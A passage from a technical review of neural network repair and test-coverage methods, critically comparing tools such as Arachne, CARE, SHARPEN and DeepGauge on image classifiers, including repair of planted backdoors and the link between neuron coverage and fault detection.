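Successes usually far outnumber failures, so even a low break rate can cancel out a high repair rate. Suppose a network classifies 900 of 1,000 images correctly and a repair corrects 30 of the 100 failures. If the break rate is 2%, the repair breaks 18 successes and accuracy rises from 90% to 91.2%, but if it is 5%, the repair breaks 45 and accuracy falls to 88.5%. The more accurate the network is initially, the lower the break rate must be for the same repair rate to improve it. At 99% accuracy, a repair rate of 30% produces a net gain only if the break rate is below about 0.3%.

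### Weights with a large gradient and a large impact

Arachne, the tool that Sohn, Kang and Yoo built, considers only the weights that lead into the output layer. They reasoned that changes closer to the input would disturb more of the network. For the weight from neuron i to class j, Arachne computes two numbers on the failing images. With the usual loss function for classifiers, they are

gradient = (pⱼ − yⱼ) × oᵢ

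forward impact = oᵢ × wᵢⱼ

Here oᵢ is the neuron's activation, wᵢⱼ is the weight, and pⱼ is the probability the network gives to class j. yⱼ is 1 for the correct class and 0 for the others. If a network shown a picture of a cat gives "cat" a probability of 0.3 and "dog" 0.6, a neuron with an activation of 2 has a gradient of −1.4 on its weight to "cat" and 1.2 on its weight to "dog". The gradient measures how much a small change in the weight would reduce the error, while the forward impact measures how much the weight contributes to the current output.

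Arachne first keeps the weights with the largest gradients, 20 for each failing image. It then selects from these every weight that no other weight exceeds in both gradient and impact. Suppose weight A has a gradient of 1.4 and an impact of 0.2, B has 1.2 and 1.0, and C has 0.9 and 0.8. Arachne keeps A and B but drops C, because B is higher on both measures.

It then looks for better values with particle swarm optimization, which repeatedly moves each of 100 candidate solutions towards its own best position so far and the best position in the swarm. A candidate scores well if it corrects the failing images and preserves the right answers on 200 others.

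In the first experiment, Sohn and colleagues stopped training three networks early, while each still misclassified more than 10% of its training images. They ran Arachne 30 times on each network, with one randomly chosen misclassified image per run. It corrected the error without causing new ones among the 200 images the network had classified correctly in 6 runs on pictures of clothing, 19 on traffic signs and 11 on CIFAR-10.

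The scoring formula may explain some of the unsuccessful runs:

(failures corrected + 1) / (loss on failures + 1) + (successes kept + 1) / (loss on successes + 1)

With one failure and 200 successes, correcting the failure adds less than 2 to the score. If the loss is an average per image, a rise from 0.10 to 0.12 on the successes lowers the score by 3.3. The search is therefore unlikely to accept a correction that makes the network even slightly less confident in its other answers.

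Changing randomly selected last-layer weights repaired nothing on any of the three networks. This was a weak baseline, because Sohn and colleagues set the number of random weights equal to the number of failing images, so each random attempt changed only one weight. On CIFAR-10, only weights into the correct class or the wrongly predicted class can reverse the result, and these make up a fifth of the last layer. With 43 kinds of traffic sign, they make up less than a twentieth. The neuron feeding the weight must also be active for the change to have any effect.

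Random selection is more fairly compared with selection by gradient alone, which also changed one weight. Gradient selection succeeded in 8 of 30 runs on traffic signs and 6 of 30 on CIFAR-10, so the gradient helps find a weight that can correct the failure.

The second experiment targeted cats that the CIFAR-10 network misclassified as dogs. Each run used five such images. Arachne reduced this error by 27.5% on the training images and 21.3% on the test images, and broke almost none of the 200 correctly classified images used in the search. But on the 10,000 test images, it corrected 106 errors on average and introduced 98 new ones. Ninety of the newly correct images were cats, and 51 of the newly wrong ones were dogs, so the repair had mostly made the network more likely to output "cat". Retraining on the same images corrected 549 test images and broke 452, with the new errors spread over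 more classes.

On a fully trained CIFAR-10 network, Arachne corrected 15 of 20 failures one after another. These repairs lowered accuracy on 5,000 other images from 72.3% to 70%, a net loss of about 115 correct answers.

The later version of the paper, *Arachne*, replaces particle swarm optimization with differential evolution, another search method, and adds experiments on a gender classifier with a fairness problem and a network that classifies the sentiment of tweets. *FairFLRep* (Openja, Arcaini and colleagues, 2025) adapts the localization to unfairness. It sorts the images by group, such as men and women, and by whether the network classified them correctly, then computes gradients and forward impacts within each subset. On four image collections and four tabular datasets, FairFLRep consistently improved fairness more than existing methods such as Arachne. An ablation, which removed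 parts of the method to see what each contributed, supported considering fairness in both the localization and the search.

### Setting a neuron's value

Arachne's measures come from the network as it runs normally. Sun, Sun and colleagues (2022), in *Causality-Based Neural Network Repair*, intervene on neurons instead. Their tool, CARE, holds one hidden neuron at a chosen value β, runs the network on many sampled inputs, and averages the amount of bad behaviour, y:

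effect of neuron x = E[y | do(x = β)]

The "do" means that the experimenter sets the neuron's value, overriding the one the input would have produced. For a backdoor, y is the network's output for the class the attacker chose. For unfairness, y is the difference between the outputs for two people who differ only in a protected attribute, such as gender. If holding neuron A at β brings the average output for the attacker's class to 0.9, and holding neuron B at β brings it to 0.5, A ranks higher.

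This is much closer to the cause definition of a faulty neuron than a suspiciousness score is. A neuron with no outgoing weights can't change y, so it can't rank high merely because it is active when the network fails. Rescaling can still affect the ranking if every neuron gets the same β, since a value of 1 may be typical for one neuron and extreme for another.

CARE selects the top 10% of neurons and adjusts their weights with particle swarm optimization to minimize a weighted sum of bad behavior and accuracy loss.

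Backdoors make good test cases for repair because they are undisputed faults and the network can work well without them. Sun and colleagues planted one in each of three image networks, with a small white square as the trigger. The attacks succeeded on over 98% of images before repair and on less than 1.5% afterwards, with almost no loss of accuracy. However, CARE had to reconstruct the trigger, and the final measurement used the reconstruction rather than the original square. The search also seems to have used the same test images as that measurement.

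The more informative experiment replaced CARE's neurons with others and left the rest of the procedure unchanged. Besides the backdoors, it covered three networks that advise drones on avoiding collisions and three that make predictions about people, such as whether someone earns over $50,000. The table averages the published results for each task. (The averages for random neurons in the paper's text don't match its own table.)

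| | CARE | Gradient | Random | All neurons |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Backdoors: reduction in attack success | 99% | 27% | 6% | 36% |
| Collision avoidance: reduction in safety violations | 99.8% | 36% | 24% | 74% |
| Unfairness: reduction | 62% | 74% | 74% | 68% |
| Unfairness: accuracy lost, in points | 1.5 | 17.8 | 11.8 | 20.1 |

The choice of neurons made a large difference for backdoors and safety violations. The column for all neurons is harder to interpret, because the search had many more weights to adjust in the same time and didn't converge.

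Repairing randomly chosen neurons reduced unfairness more than repairing the ones CARE selected, but accuracy fell sharply. A network that gives everyone the same answer treats all groups alike, so damaging a network can make it fairer by this measure. After the random repairs, the income network's accuracy was 74% to 78%, about what it would score by always predicting an income below $50,000, which is true of roughly three quarters of the people in that data. Localization helped here by preserving accuracy, a benefit that a comparison of unfairness alone would not show.

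Sun and colleagues say that gradient methods rely on statistical correlations, while CARE finds causes. *Causality-Driven Neural Network Repair* (2025) criticizes conventional repair methods such as fine-tuning on similar grounds. The criticism applies to suspiciousness scores but does not apply to gradients, because a gradient gives the effect of a very small change to the neuron, which is also an intervention. CARE makes larger changes, which can reveal effects that a small one misses, for example when a neuron matters only above a certain activation.

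### Comparing a backdoored network with a clean one

A newer method uses the Shapley value from game theory, which divides a team's winnings among its players. Each player's share is the average of what they add over every order in which the team could assemble. Suppose neuron A alone adds 2 to the output for a class, neuron B alone adds nothing, and together they add 6. If A comes first, it adds 2 and B adds 4. If B comes first, it adds 0 and A adds 6. Averaging over the two orders gives A a share of 4 and B a share of 2. Unlike DeepFault's scores, these shares reflect what neurons do in combination.

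A real network has too many orders to evaluate, so *Shapley-Guided Neural Repair Approach via Derivative-Free Optimization* (Sun, Chen and colleagues, 2026) uses an approximation called Deep SHAP, which needs only one backward pass. The paper's tool, SHARPEN, computes each neuron's contribution on images with the trigger, once in the backdoored network and once in a clean version from before the attack. A neuron's score is the absolute difference between its two contributions, and a layer's score is the average over its neurons. SHARPEN picks the highest-scoring layers, then the highest-scoring neurons within them. The search method CMA-ES then adjusts those neurons' weights, learning during the search which weights work best when changed together.

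In one experiment, the researchers planted a backdoor in VGG13, a convolutional network for CIFAR-10, by training it for ten more rounds on data that included altered images. They used 1,000 test images for the repair and the rest to check the result. The attack's success rate fell from 97% to about 1%, and accuracy fell from 86.1% to about 85.6%. They then repeated the repair with random neurons and with SHARPEN's lowest-ranked ones. They ran the same comparison on adversarial examples from FGSM, a simple gradient-based attack, and on unfairness between racial groups in the census data.

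| Reduction in the problem | Top-ranked neurons | Random | Lowest-ranked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Backdoor, VGG13 | 99.1% | 0.5% | 0.1% |
| Adversarial examples, VGG13 | 95.0% | 0.5% | 0.7% |
| Racial unfairness, census data | 90.8% | 36.4% | 16.7% |

This is strong evidence that SHARPEN's selection matters, but it doesn't separate the choice of layers from the choice of neurons. In a similar network, VGG16, the two highest-scoring layers were the last two fully connected ones. If the random neurons came from the whole network, most were probably in other layers, and random neurons from the same layers might have done much better. Eniser and colleagues matched their random neurons by layer for this reason.

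The optimizer doesn't seem to explain the results. With a different search method on the same neurons, the average reduction in unfairness rose from 78% to 87%, while the loss of accuracy grew from 1.8% to 3%.

Requiring a clean copy of the network limits the method's use against backdoors, since an owner who still has that copy could go back to it. It also makes localization easier, because the scores show where the two networks differ. A developer trying to fix an ordinary misclassification has no correct network to compare with.

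Results on one network don't always carry over to another. In the same study, CARE reduced the success of three kinds of backdoor by about 98% on VGG13 but by less than 2% on VGG16, where it ran for 11 hours. SHARPEN took three minutes on VGG16 and reduced the success of the three attacks by 87% to almost 100%, though removing one of the backdoors lowered the network's accuracy by 11%.

### Repair guided by hit spectra

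GenMuNN is the repair method closest to DeepFault. It ranks weights by spectrum analysis, makes mutants by changing the suspicious weights, and uses a genetic algorithm to search for better variants. *A Comprehensive Study of Deep Learning Model Fixing Approaches* (You, Mo and colleagues, 2025) tested it on five networks. It corrected no failures on four of them, despite running for almost 39 hours on CIFAR-10.

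This is a poor result for the method but doesn't show that its ranking was wrong. You et al. note that GenMuNN strictly limits how much it changes the weights, so it may have chosen useful weights and then barely changed them. A repair experiment tests the localization and the search together. Testing the ranking alone would require applying a stronger search method to the weights GenMuNN chose and to random weights, then comparing the results.

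Other tools use spectra less directly. *ArchRepair* (2021) combines neuron suspiciousness with the gradients of the weights to decide which block of layers to repair. MOON uses suspicious neurons to choose images for retraining. Openja and colleagues object that MOON finds only correlations because it relies on activation frequencies, and that retraining doesn't directly adjust the weights responsible for unfair decisions.

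### Sixteen methods compared

A study by You and colleagues, published in December 2025, is the broadest comparison of repair methods so far. They tested 16 methods on image classifiers ranging from a small network for MNIST to a 249-layer network for ImageNet, which has 1,000 classes. Six methods retrain or fine-tune the whole model, two repair particular layers, and eight repair particular neurons or weights. They scored each method on images that were not used for the repair, which many earlier evaluations failed to do.

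| Average result | Whole model | Layers | Neurons |
|---|---|---|---|
| Failures corrected | 14.8% | 6.0% | 7.3% |
| Relative change in accuracy | +0.17% | −0.50% | −1.01% |
| Test images newly misclassified | 1.94% | 0.94% | 1.72% |

The top and bottom rows have different denominators. The first is a share of the failures, and the last is a share of all test images. (The published formula for the first divides by all images, but the accuracies fit only if the denominator is the failures.)

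The trade-off is easier to see in numbers of images than in rates. On CIFAR-10, the original network misclassified 689 of the 5,000 test images. The table below gives approximate averages over three runs for six of the neuron-level methods.

| Method | How it chooses what to change | Failures corrected | Successes broken |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arachne | Gradient and forward impact | 37 | 38 |
| CARE | Effect of setting a neuron's value | 8 | 18 |
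| GenMuNN | Hit spectrum | 0 | 0 |
| I-REPAIR | Gradients on failures compared with successes | 135 | 368 |
| NeuRecover | Comparison with earlier stages of training | 47 | 69 |
| VERE | Estimated benefit of repairing each neuron | 4 | 3 |

None of these repair methods made the network noticeably more accurate. If they had found only the weights responsible for the failures, they should have corrected far more misclassifications than they introduced. I-REPAIR corrected the most but introduced nearly three for each one it corrected. Arachne corrected about as many as it introduced, much as it had with cats and dogs six years earlier.

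Whole-model methods did better overall, but their results also varied widely. Apricot, which trains 20 extra models on different parts of the training data to work out how the weights should change, corrected over 70% of the failures on MNIST and raised accuracy by 1.2%. It took nearly 14 hours, compared with about a minute for Arachne. On a harder variant of CIFAR-10, it corrected only 2.6% of the failures. Across all methods and networks, You and colleagues found that in 11 of 63 cases, a method corrected more than 5% of the failures without reducing accuracy. Ten of those cases involved whole-model methods.

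Repairs also affected other properties, and no method did well on every measure. HUDD, which retrains on representative failures, was among the best for accuracy but made every network easier to fool with adversarial examples. INNER, a neuron-level method, reduced unfairness by 34% on a dataset of faces, while 3M-DNN, a layer-level method, increased it by 44%.

The comparison is better evidence of these tools' practical value than of how well they localize faults. A whole-model method can perform better because it learns from more images or adjusts more weights, even if a neuron-level method has ranked the neurons correctly. The comparison does weaken one common argument for localization, that changing only a few weights protects the network's other answers. Neuron-level methods corrected half as many failures as whole-model ones but made nearly as many correct answers wrong.

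### Larger networks and language models

Repair rates fell sharply as networks grew. Arachne corrected 12.7% of the failures on MNIST, 5.4% on CIFAR-10 and 0.3% on ImageNet. You et al. conclude that large language models need more scalable methods. The SHARPEN researchers say the computation needed to estimate Shapley values is an obstacle to using their method on these models.

The closest evidence from language models is the work on hallucination neurons. Cavus and colleagues' experiment failed as a repair, because silencing the neurons made the model slightly less accurate. The two measures of repair are also harder to apply to language models. An image classifier gives one answer, which is either the correct label or not, but a language model's reply may be right in one sentence and wrong in the next. It is also difficult to choose a set of successes that covers everything the model should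 still be able to do.

### Where a repair works and where a fault began

A successful repair may compensate for a fault that began elsewhere. Arachne, for example, changes only the last layer. Suppose a network misreads crossed 7s because an early neuron fails to detect the bar. Arachne may correct some of the 7s by strengthening the link between another active neuron and the answer "7", but the early neuron will still miss the bar.

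Sohn and colleagues ask whether a misbehaving network contains a fault at all. They describe their repairs as shifting the network's "internal priority" rather than teaching it anything new, and they consider such patches useful until proper retraining is possible.

When researchers plant a backdoor in a network, they know which images trigger it but not which neurons carry it, because training on the altered images can change every weight. They can check that a repair stops the attack, but they have no known answer to compare the neuron ranking against. Corrupting the weights of one chosen neuron would provide that answer, though a repair could still succeed by changing a different neuron that compensates for the damage.

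Kim and colleagues found that faults in training programs also have many possible fixes besides the known ones. In their repair experiments, trying random settings often worked better than AutoTrainer, the most advanced software engineering repair tool they compared. When many changes can correct a failure, a repair is evidence that the fault was located correctly only if it clearly works better than random changes of the same number and kind.

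## Neuron coverage and its finer versions

Suspiciousness scores and repairs both depend on the test suite, because a tester can only count or correct failures that the suite contains. Neuron coverage is an attempt to measure how thorough the suite is, as statement coverage does for ordinary code. Pei, Cao and colleagues (2017), in *DeepXplore*, defined it as

neuron coverage = (neurons whose activation exceeds t on at least one input) / (all neurons)

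where t is the threshold. The formula printed in the paper has the symbol for "for all inputs" where it needs "for at least one input". Read literally, it would count only neurons that are active on every input, so adding tests could never raise coverage. The paper's text makes clear that one input is enough, and Sun, Huang and colleagues (2018), in *Testing Deep Neural Networks*, restate the definition that way.

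### Threshold and scaling

Suppose a layer has four neurons and the test suite has two images, which produce these activations:

| | Neuron 1 | Neuron 2 | Neuron 3 | Neuron 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Image 1 | 4 | 2 | 1 | 0 |
| Image 2 | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0 | 0 |

With a threshold of 0, three of the four neurons are active on at least one image, so coverage is 75%. Coverage falls to 50% with a threshold of 1.5 and to 25% with a threshold of 3.

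In some experiments, Pei and colleagues first scaled the activations to run from 0 to 1, separately for each layer and each input:

scaled activation = (activation − lowest in the layer) / (highest in the layer − lowest in the layer)

After scaling, the activations are 1, 0.5, 0.25 and 0 for image 1, and 0.5, 1, 0 and 0 for image 2. With a threshold of 0.75, coverage is 50% with scaling and 75% without it. With scaling, neuron 2 counts as active on image 2, where its raw activation is 0.2, but not on image 1, where its raw activation is ten times as high. The most active neuron in a layer always scales to 1, so even a faint image activates at least one neuron per layer.

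In *DeepGauge*, Ma, Juefei-Xu and colleagues (2018) object to this scaling because the same scaled value means different things for different inputs. They also object to using one threshold for every neuron, because neurons have different typical ranges.

### Coverage and the hit spectrum

Neuron coverage and DeepFault's scores start from the same record of whether each neuron was active on each input. To compute coverage, the tester only checks whether a neuron was ever active, so she doesn't need to know which answers were right. For the hit spectrum, she counts how often the neuron was active when the network failed (AF) and when it succeeded (AS). A neuron is therefore covered exactly when AF + AS is at least 1.

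In the earlier comparison of the three formulas, neuron B had a Tarantula score of 0.93 and the always-active neuron C had 0.5. Both count equally towards coverage, and so does a neuron that is active only on a single success and scores 0. Correcting wrong labels could change the scores but not the coverage.

A suspiciousness score needs the on/off record, but it doesn't need high coverage. A suite that activates 40% of the neurons and contains plenty of failures gives usable scores for those neurons, while a suite with 100% coverage and no failures gives no useful scores. The scores may therefore still be useful even if coverage turns out to be a poor measure of a test suite. Problems with the on/off record, such as the arbitrary threshold, affect both the scores and coverage.

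### DeepXplore's case for the measure

Pei and colleagues motivate neuron coverage with the example of a network that distinguishes faces from cars, in which one neuron detects noses and another detects red. The network might mistake a clown's red nose for a car, but ordinary tests would rarely activate both neurons at once. This is a good argument for testing combinations of neurons, but neuron coverage doesn't measure combinations. An ordinary face and a red car would cover both neurons without ever activating them together.

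Their experiments first compared neuron coverage with code coverage. They ran ten random test inputs through each of 15 networks, which classified digits or photographs, detected malicious files, or steered cars. These inputs ran every line of the networks' code, but activated only 26% to 33% of the neurons in the digit networks and at most 1.5% in the photograph networks. A neuron counted as activated if its output exceeded 0.75, after scaling where the layers' output ranges differed. This shows that code coverage is useless for judging tests of a network, but not that neuron coverage is useful, since many other measures would also be far from their maximum after ten inputs.

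The full MNIST test set covered 57.7%, 76.4% and 83.6% of the neurons in LeNet-1, LeNet-4 and LeNet-5, also with a threshold of 0.75. These figures are hard to compare across studies. *Importance-Driven Deep Learning System Testing* (Gerasimou, Eniser and colleagues, 2020) reports 23.8%, 63.7% and 75.3% for networks of the same three types, with identical accuracies and the same threshold. The two studies may have counted different neurons. DeepXplore's LeNet-1 has 52, and no whole number out of 52 gives 23.8%, but 10 out of 42 does. Sun and colleagues say that a few training images can be enough to reach 100% with a threshold of 0.

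Pei and colleagues also compared pairs of images on LeNet-5, which has 268 neurons by their count. Each image activated about 84 neurons. Two images of the same digit shared 74 active neurons on average, and two images of different digits shared 46, so a same-digit pair covered about 94 neurons in total and a different-digit pair about 121. The threshold must have been lower here, or the scaling different, because ten images covered only 69 neurons in the earlier experiment. Coverage responds to variety in the digits, but a tester can already see that variety from the labels. It would be more useful to show that coverage reveals variety among images of the same digit.

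DeepXplore is also a tool for generating tests. It starts from an image that several networks assign to the same class c, picks one of the networks at random, and picks a neuron that no test has yet activated. It then alters the image by following the gradient of

(sum of the other networks' probabilities for c) − λ₁ × (the chosen network's probability for c) + λ₂ × (the neuron's activation)

until the networks disagree. At least one of them must then be wrong, assuming the image has a single right answer, so nobody has to label the image. The weights λ₁ and λ₂ set the balance between the three goals. In one case, darkening a road image made a driving network turn right into a guardrail instead of left.

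To see what the coverage term adds, Pei and colleagues ran the tool on 2,000 MNIST images, three times with λ₂ set to 0 and three times with it set to 1. Including the term raised neuron coverage by only 1.1 to 1.3 percentage points. The altered images were 7% to 30% further from the originals, and the number of disagreements fell by 10% to 14%. Pei and colleagues call this distance "diversity" and argue that more varied failures are worth having even if there are fewer of them. But they measure the distance from each altered image to its original, not between altered images, so darkening every image by the same large amount would also score well.

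### DeepGauge's finer criteria

A neuron counts towards coverage after a single activation, even if its later activations are very different. Ma and colleagues proposed criteria that take more of each neuron's activation range into account. They run the training set through the network and record each neuron's lowest and highest activation. They call the range between these two values the major function region and everything outside it the corner-case region.

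Suppose a neuron's training activations run from 0 to 10, and five test images give 1.5, 3, 3.5, 9 and 11. With k = 5, the sections are 0 to 2, 2 to 4, and so on up to 10.

| Criterion | Formula for a network of N neurons | This neuron |
|---|---|---|
| k-multisection coverage | sections reached, added up over all neurons / (k × N) | 3 of 5 sections |
| Boundary coverage | (neurons that exceed their training maximum + neurons that fall below their training minimum) / (2 × N) | 1 of 2 corners |
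| Strong activation coverage | neurons that exceed their training maximum / N | covered |
| Top-k coverage | neurons that are among the k most active in their layer on at least one input / N | depends on the rest of the layer |

In the earlier four-neuron layer, neuron 1 is the most active on image 1 and neuron 2 on image 2, so top-1 coverage is 50%. *DeepGauge* also counts top-k patterns, the distinct combinations of top-k neurons across all layers. The two images give two patterns with k = 1 but only one with k = 2, because neurons 1 and 2 are the two most active neurons on both images.

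The definitions vary a little between papers. *A Survey of Safety and Trustworthiness of Deep Neural Networks* (2018) counts a neuron as multisection-covered only if the tests reach all its sections, so the example neuron would contribute nothing instead of three fifths.

Using each neuron's own training range solves the problem of a common threshold. Rescaling a ReLU neuron multiplies its range and its test activations by the same factor, so multisection, boundary and strong activation coverage stay the same. Top-k coverage can still change, because it compares neurons with one another.

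The finer criteria have their own oddities. If a ReLU neuron outputs 0 on any training image, no test can push it below its minimum, so full boundary coverage is impossible. An input reaches at most one section per neuron, so full k-multisection coverage needs at least k inputs. *DeepGini* (2019) points out that nearly all single tests therefore have the same k-multisection coverage, so the criterion is useless for ranking them. The number of top-k patterns can be little more than a count of the test images. Even with k = 1, 5,000 test images produced 4,999 patterns on VGG-19, a network for ImageNet photographs.

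Ma and colleagues tested the criteria by adding adversarial examples to the original test images. On LeNet-4, examples from the JSMA attack raised 10,000-multisection coverage from 39.7% to 52.3%, and strong activation coverage from 13.5% to 27.7%. Plain neuron coverage hardly changed at any of the four thresholds they tried. They concluded that raising coverage under their criteria could to some extent improve fault detection. *Correlations between Deep Neural Network Model Coverage Criteria and Model Quality* (Yan, Tao and colleagues, 2020) and other papers have since disputed this claim.

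The experiment has no proper control. Adding adversarial examples doubled the MNIST test set from 10,000 images to 20,000, and adding images can never lower coverage. Another 10,000 ordinary digits would probably have raised multisection coverage too, so we can't tell how much of the rise came from the images being adversarial.

### Surprise and pairs of neurons

Kim, Feldt and Yoo (2018), in *Guiding Deep Learning System Testing using Surprise Adequacy*, argue that counting neurons discards too much information, such as how far an activation exceeds the training range. They instead measure how unusual an input's activations are as a whole, compared with those from the training set. In the likelihood version, surprise is −log(density), where the density estimates how common similar activations were in training. The distance version is

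surprise = a / b

where a is the distance from the new input's activations to those of the nearest training input with the same predicted class, and b is the distance from that training input to the nearest one in another class. If a is 3 and b is 6, the surprise is 0.5.

To compute surprise coverage, testers divide the range from 0 to a chosen upper limit into equal intervals and take the share that contain at least one input's surprise. With a limit of 2 and four intervals, inputs with surprises of 0.4, 0.5 and 1.2 fall into two intervals, so coverage is 50%. The limit is necessary because surprise can be arbitrarily high. As Kim and colleagues note, a traffic sign would have high surprise for a classifier of animal photographs but would not be a relevant test. This measure has no on/off threshold for neurons, so it is further from the hit spectrum than the other criteria.

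Sun and colleagues modelled their criteria on modified condition/decision coverage (MC/DC), which aviation guidance prescribes for the most critical software. For a program that brakes if the car is moving and there is an obstacle or a red light, MC/DC requires tests showing that each of these three conditions can by itself change whether the program brakes.

The closest equivalent of modified condition/decision coverage for networks is sign-sign coverage, which applies to pairs of neurons in adjacent layers. Two inputs cover a pair if both neurons switch between active and inactive while every other neuron in the earlier layer does not switch. Three variants replace one or both switches with a sufficiently large change in value. Full sign-sign coverage guarantees full neuron coverage at a threshold of 0, because the later neuron in each covered pair is active on one of the two inputs.

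This doesn't isolate causes as well as MC/DC does. In the paper's example, a neuron in the earlier layer goes from 0.4 to inactive, a neuron in the next layer goes from 0.8 to −14 before ReLU, and the pair counts as covered. But switching off the earlier neuron alone would only lower the later one to 0, which still counts as active under the paper's definition. The drop to −14 comes from another neuron in the earlier layer, which rises from 0 to 2 and has a weight of −7. Its sign doesn't change under that definition, so the criterion treats it as constant.

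Other proposals also go beyond single neurons. *Themis* (2024) lists DeepCT, which covers combinations of neurons within a layer, and DeepPath, which covers connected sequences of neurons.

### Importance-driven coverage

The three researchers who developed DeepFault later proposed importance-driven coverage with Alper Cakan. This criterion is based on combinations of activations among the few neurons that contribute most to the network's answers. These neurons needn't be suspicious, since they are selected without regard to which answers were wrong. Gerasimou and colleagues call them high-risk because the network's answers depend so heavily on them.

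The method has three steps:

1. Choose a layer, usually the last hidden one. Use layer-wise relevance propagation, the technique that NP-SBFL later used, to measure how much each neuron contributed on each training image, and keep the m neurons with the highest totals.
2. Group each chosen neuron's training activations into clusters of similar values. A standard measure of how well separated the clusters are determines their number, which was between two and four per neuron in the main experiments.
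3. List every combination of one cluster per neuron. Assign each test input to the combination whose cluster centres are nearest to its activations, and compute the share of combinations that have at least one input.

Suppose m is 2, one neuron has clusters centred on 0 and 3, and the other has clusters centred on 0.5, 2 and 6. There are 2 × 3 = 6 combinations. An input with activations of 2.6 and 1.7 belongs to the combination (3, 2). If the suite reaches two of the six combinations, coverage is 33%.

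This comes closer to the problem of the red nose, because activating two neurons separately doesn't cover the combination. But the number of combinations grows very quickly, from between 64 and 486 with six neurons to between 4,096 and 69,984 with twelve. Each input covers one combination, so the 10,000 MNIST test images could cover at most 14% of 69,984. Some combinations may also be impossible for any realistic image, and the method can't exclude them.

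Gerasimou and colleagues tested whether the chosen neurons matter by altering the pixels most relevant to the network's answer. On LeNet-5, the chosen neurons' activations changed by 4.18 on average, compared with 0.93 for random neurons. This is weaker evidence than the gap suggests, because relevance is partly proportional to activation. The method therefore favours neurons with large activations, which have more room to change.

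Their comparison of criteria is more informative because it includes the kind of control that *DeepGauge* lacked. They added either adversarial examples or images with random noise to the MNIST test set. The networks still classified 97.4% of the noisy images correctly on average. The table gives coverage in percent for LeNet-5, with m = 6 for importance-driven coverage. BIM repeats FGSM's single step several times.

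| Test set | Neuron (0.75) | 1,000-multisection | Strong activation | Top-3 | Surprise (distance) | Importance-driven |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 75.3 | 69.2 | 13.8 | 88.8 | 54.9 | 47.0 |
| + noise | 75.3 | 71.5 | 13.8 | 88.8 | 57.3 | 48.1 |
| + FGSM | 75.3 | 79.6 | 71.3 | 89.1 | 83.5 | 51.6 |
| + BIM | 84.7 | 76.1 | 83.2 | 89.1 | 74.3 | 51.6 |
| + JSMA | 75.3 | 74.3 | 21.1 | 89.1 | 85.7 | 49.8 |
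| + Carlini-Wagner | 75.3 | 70.6 | 13.8 | 88.8 | 61.2 | 49.8 |

Neuron coverage was the same for harmless noise as for three of the four attacks, and top-3 coverage barely changed. Multisection coverage rose more with noise than with Carlini-Wagner examples. Importance-driven coverage was higher for every attack than for noise, but only by 1.7 to 3.5 points. These differences could be partly due to chance, because in a related experiment on the same network, importance-driven coverage for the original images had a standard deviation of 3 points over five runs. Distance-based surprise coverage was also higher for every attack than for noise, by wider margins.

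In Gerasimou and colleagues' experiment, strong activation coverage rose enormously with FGSM and BIM but did not rise with Carlini-Wagner, which makes minimal changes to the images. In Ma and colleagues' earlier experiment on LeNet-5, FGSM raised it only from 14.9% to 16.4%. The most likely explanation is that Gerasimou and colleagues used a stronger version of FGSM. If so, strong activation coverage mainly reflects how far the images have moved from the training data, and it can miss failures caused by small changes.

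## Whether higher neuron coverage finds more faults

Coverage is most useful to a tester if suites with higher coverage also expose more faults. This is hard to check because larger suites usually have higher coverage and also produce more failures.

Researchers first met this problem in ordinary code, where high coverage is weak evidence of a good test suite. *Deep Neural Network Test Coverage* (Chen, Yan and colleagues, 2020) summarises the main studies. Namin and Andrews (2009) found that in C and C++ programs, coverage was sometimes correlated with effectiveness among suites of equal size. Inozemtseva and Holmes (2014) found that in Java programs, the correlation was only low to moderate once they controlled for suite size.

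Chen and colleagues measured the effect of test-set size on coverage in networks. They started with 5,000 CIFAR-10 test images, which gave the image classifier ResNet-20 a 1,000-multisection coverage of 58.5%. Adding 5,000 adversarial Carlini-Wagner examples raised this to 63.8%, but adding the other 5,000 test images instead raised it to 64.5%. Ma and colleagues' experiment with adversarial examples did not include this control.

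### Attacks that also raise coverage

Harel-Canada and colleagues avoided the problem by giving every suite 100 images. To get suites with different coverage, they modified two standard attacks, PGD and Carlini-Wagner, so that each would also activate more neurons. The modified Carlini-Wagner attack looks for the change to an image that minimises

size of the change + α × (attack loss) + λ × Σₗ D(activations in layer l, uniform)

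The attack loss falls as the network gets closer to a wrong answer. D is the Kullback-Leibler divergence, which measures how far one distribution is from another. Here it is zero when all the neurons in a layer are equally active, and it grows as activity concentrates in a few of them. The added term therefore spreads activation across the layer, and λ sets its weight relative to the attack loss.

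They tried seven values of λ from 0 to 100,000 on eight networks, four for MNIST, two for CIFAR-10 and two that steer cars. This produced 2,095 suites. With a threshold of 0.2, the added term raised neuron coverage by an average of 17% over that of the unaltered images.

For each suite they measured attack success, which is the share of altered images that the network got wrong. They also measured how natural the images looked, using two automatic scores. The Inception Score is high if a separate image classifier recognises each image confidently and assigns the images in the suite to a variety of classes. The Fréchet Inception Distance compares the altered images with the originals using that classifier's internal features. Finally, they measured how evenly the network's predictions were spread over the classes, from 0 (all the same class) to 1 (every class equally often).

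Each property gave 64 correlations with neuron coverage, across different networks, attacks and thresholds. Naturalness was tested on fewer networks, because its measures don't suit MNIST digits, but it still reached 64 because each network was tested with two measures. A correlation of 0.7 or more counted as strong.

| Property | Strongly positive | Negative |
|---|---|---|
| Attack success | 2 of 64 | 33 of 64 |
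| Naturalness | 1 of 64 | 44 of 64 |
| Evenness of predictions | 3 of 64 | 21 of 64 |

The abstract's conclusion that higher coverage "leads to fewer defects detected" is stronger than the paper's correlations support. Of the 33 negative correlations with attack success, only one was strong and 23 were weak (between 0 and −0.3). The average correlations for each attack and threshold were mostly within 0.1 of zero. On ResNet56, one of the CIFAR-10 networks, coverage at the three higher thresholds was positively correlated with success under both attacks (0.21 to 0.59). These results are evidence against the idea that coverage reliably predicts failures, but only weak evidence that higher coverage predicts fewer of them.

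The case against neuron coverage is stronger when it comes to the naturalness of the test images. In 24 of 32 correlations using the Fréchet distance, higher coverage went with less natural images, and there were no strong correlations in the other direction.

Thirty-nine of the 64 correlations between coverage and evenness were positive, though most were weak. This general result is close to the opposite of the paper's claim that raising coverage skews the predictions. The design probably explains it, because every suite started with equal numbers of images from each class, so an attack that fails on most images leaves the predictions roughly even. Evenness therefore partly measures attack failure. For example, on the MNIST network FCNet10 under the Carlini-Wagner attack, coverage at a threshold of 0.2 had a correlation of 0.76 with attack success and −0.70 with evenness. At a threshold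 of 0, the correlations were −0.67 and 0.77.

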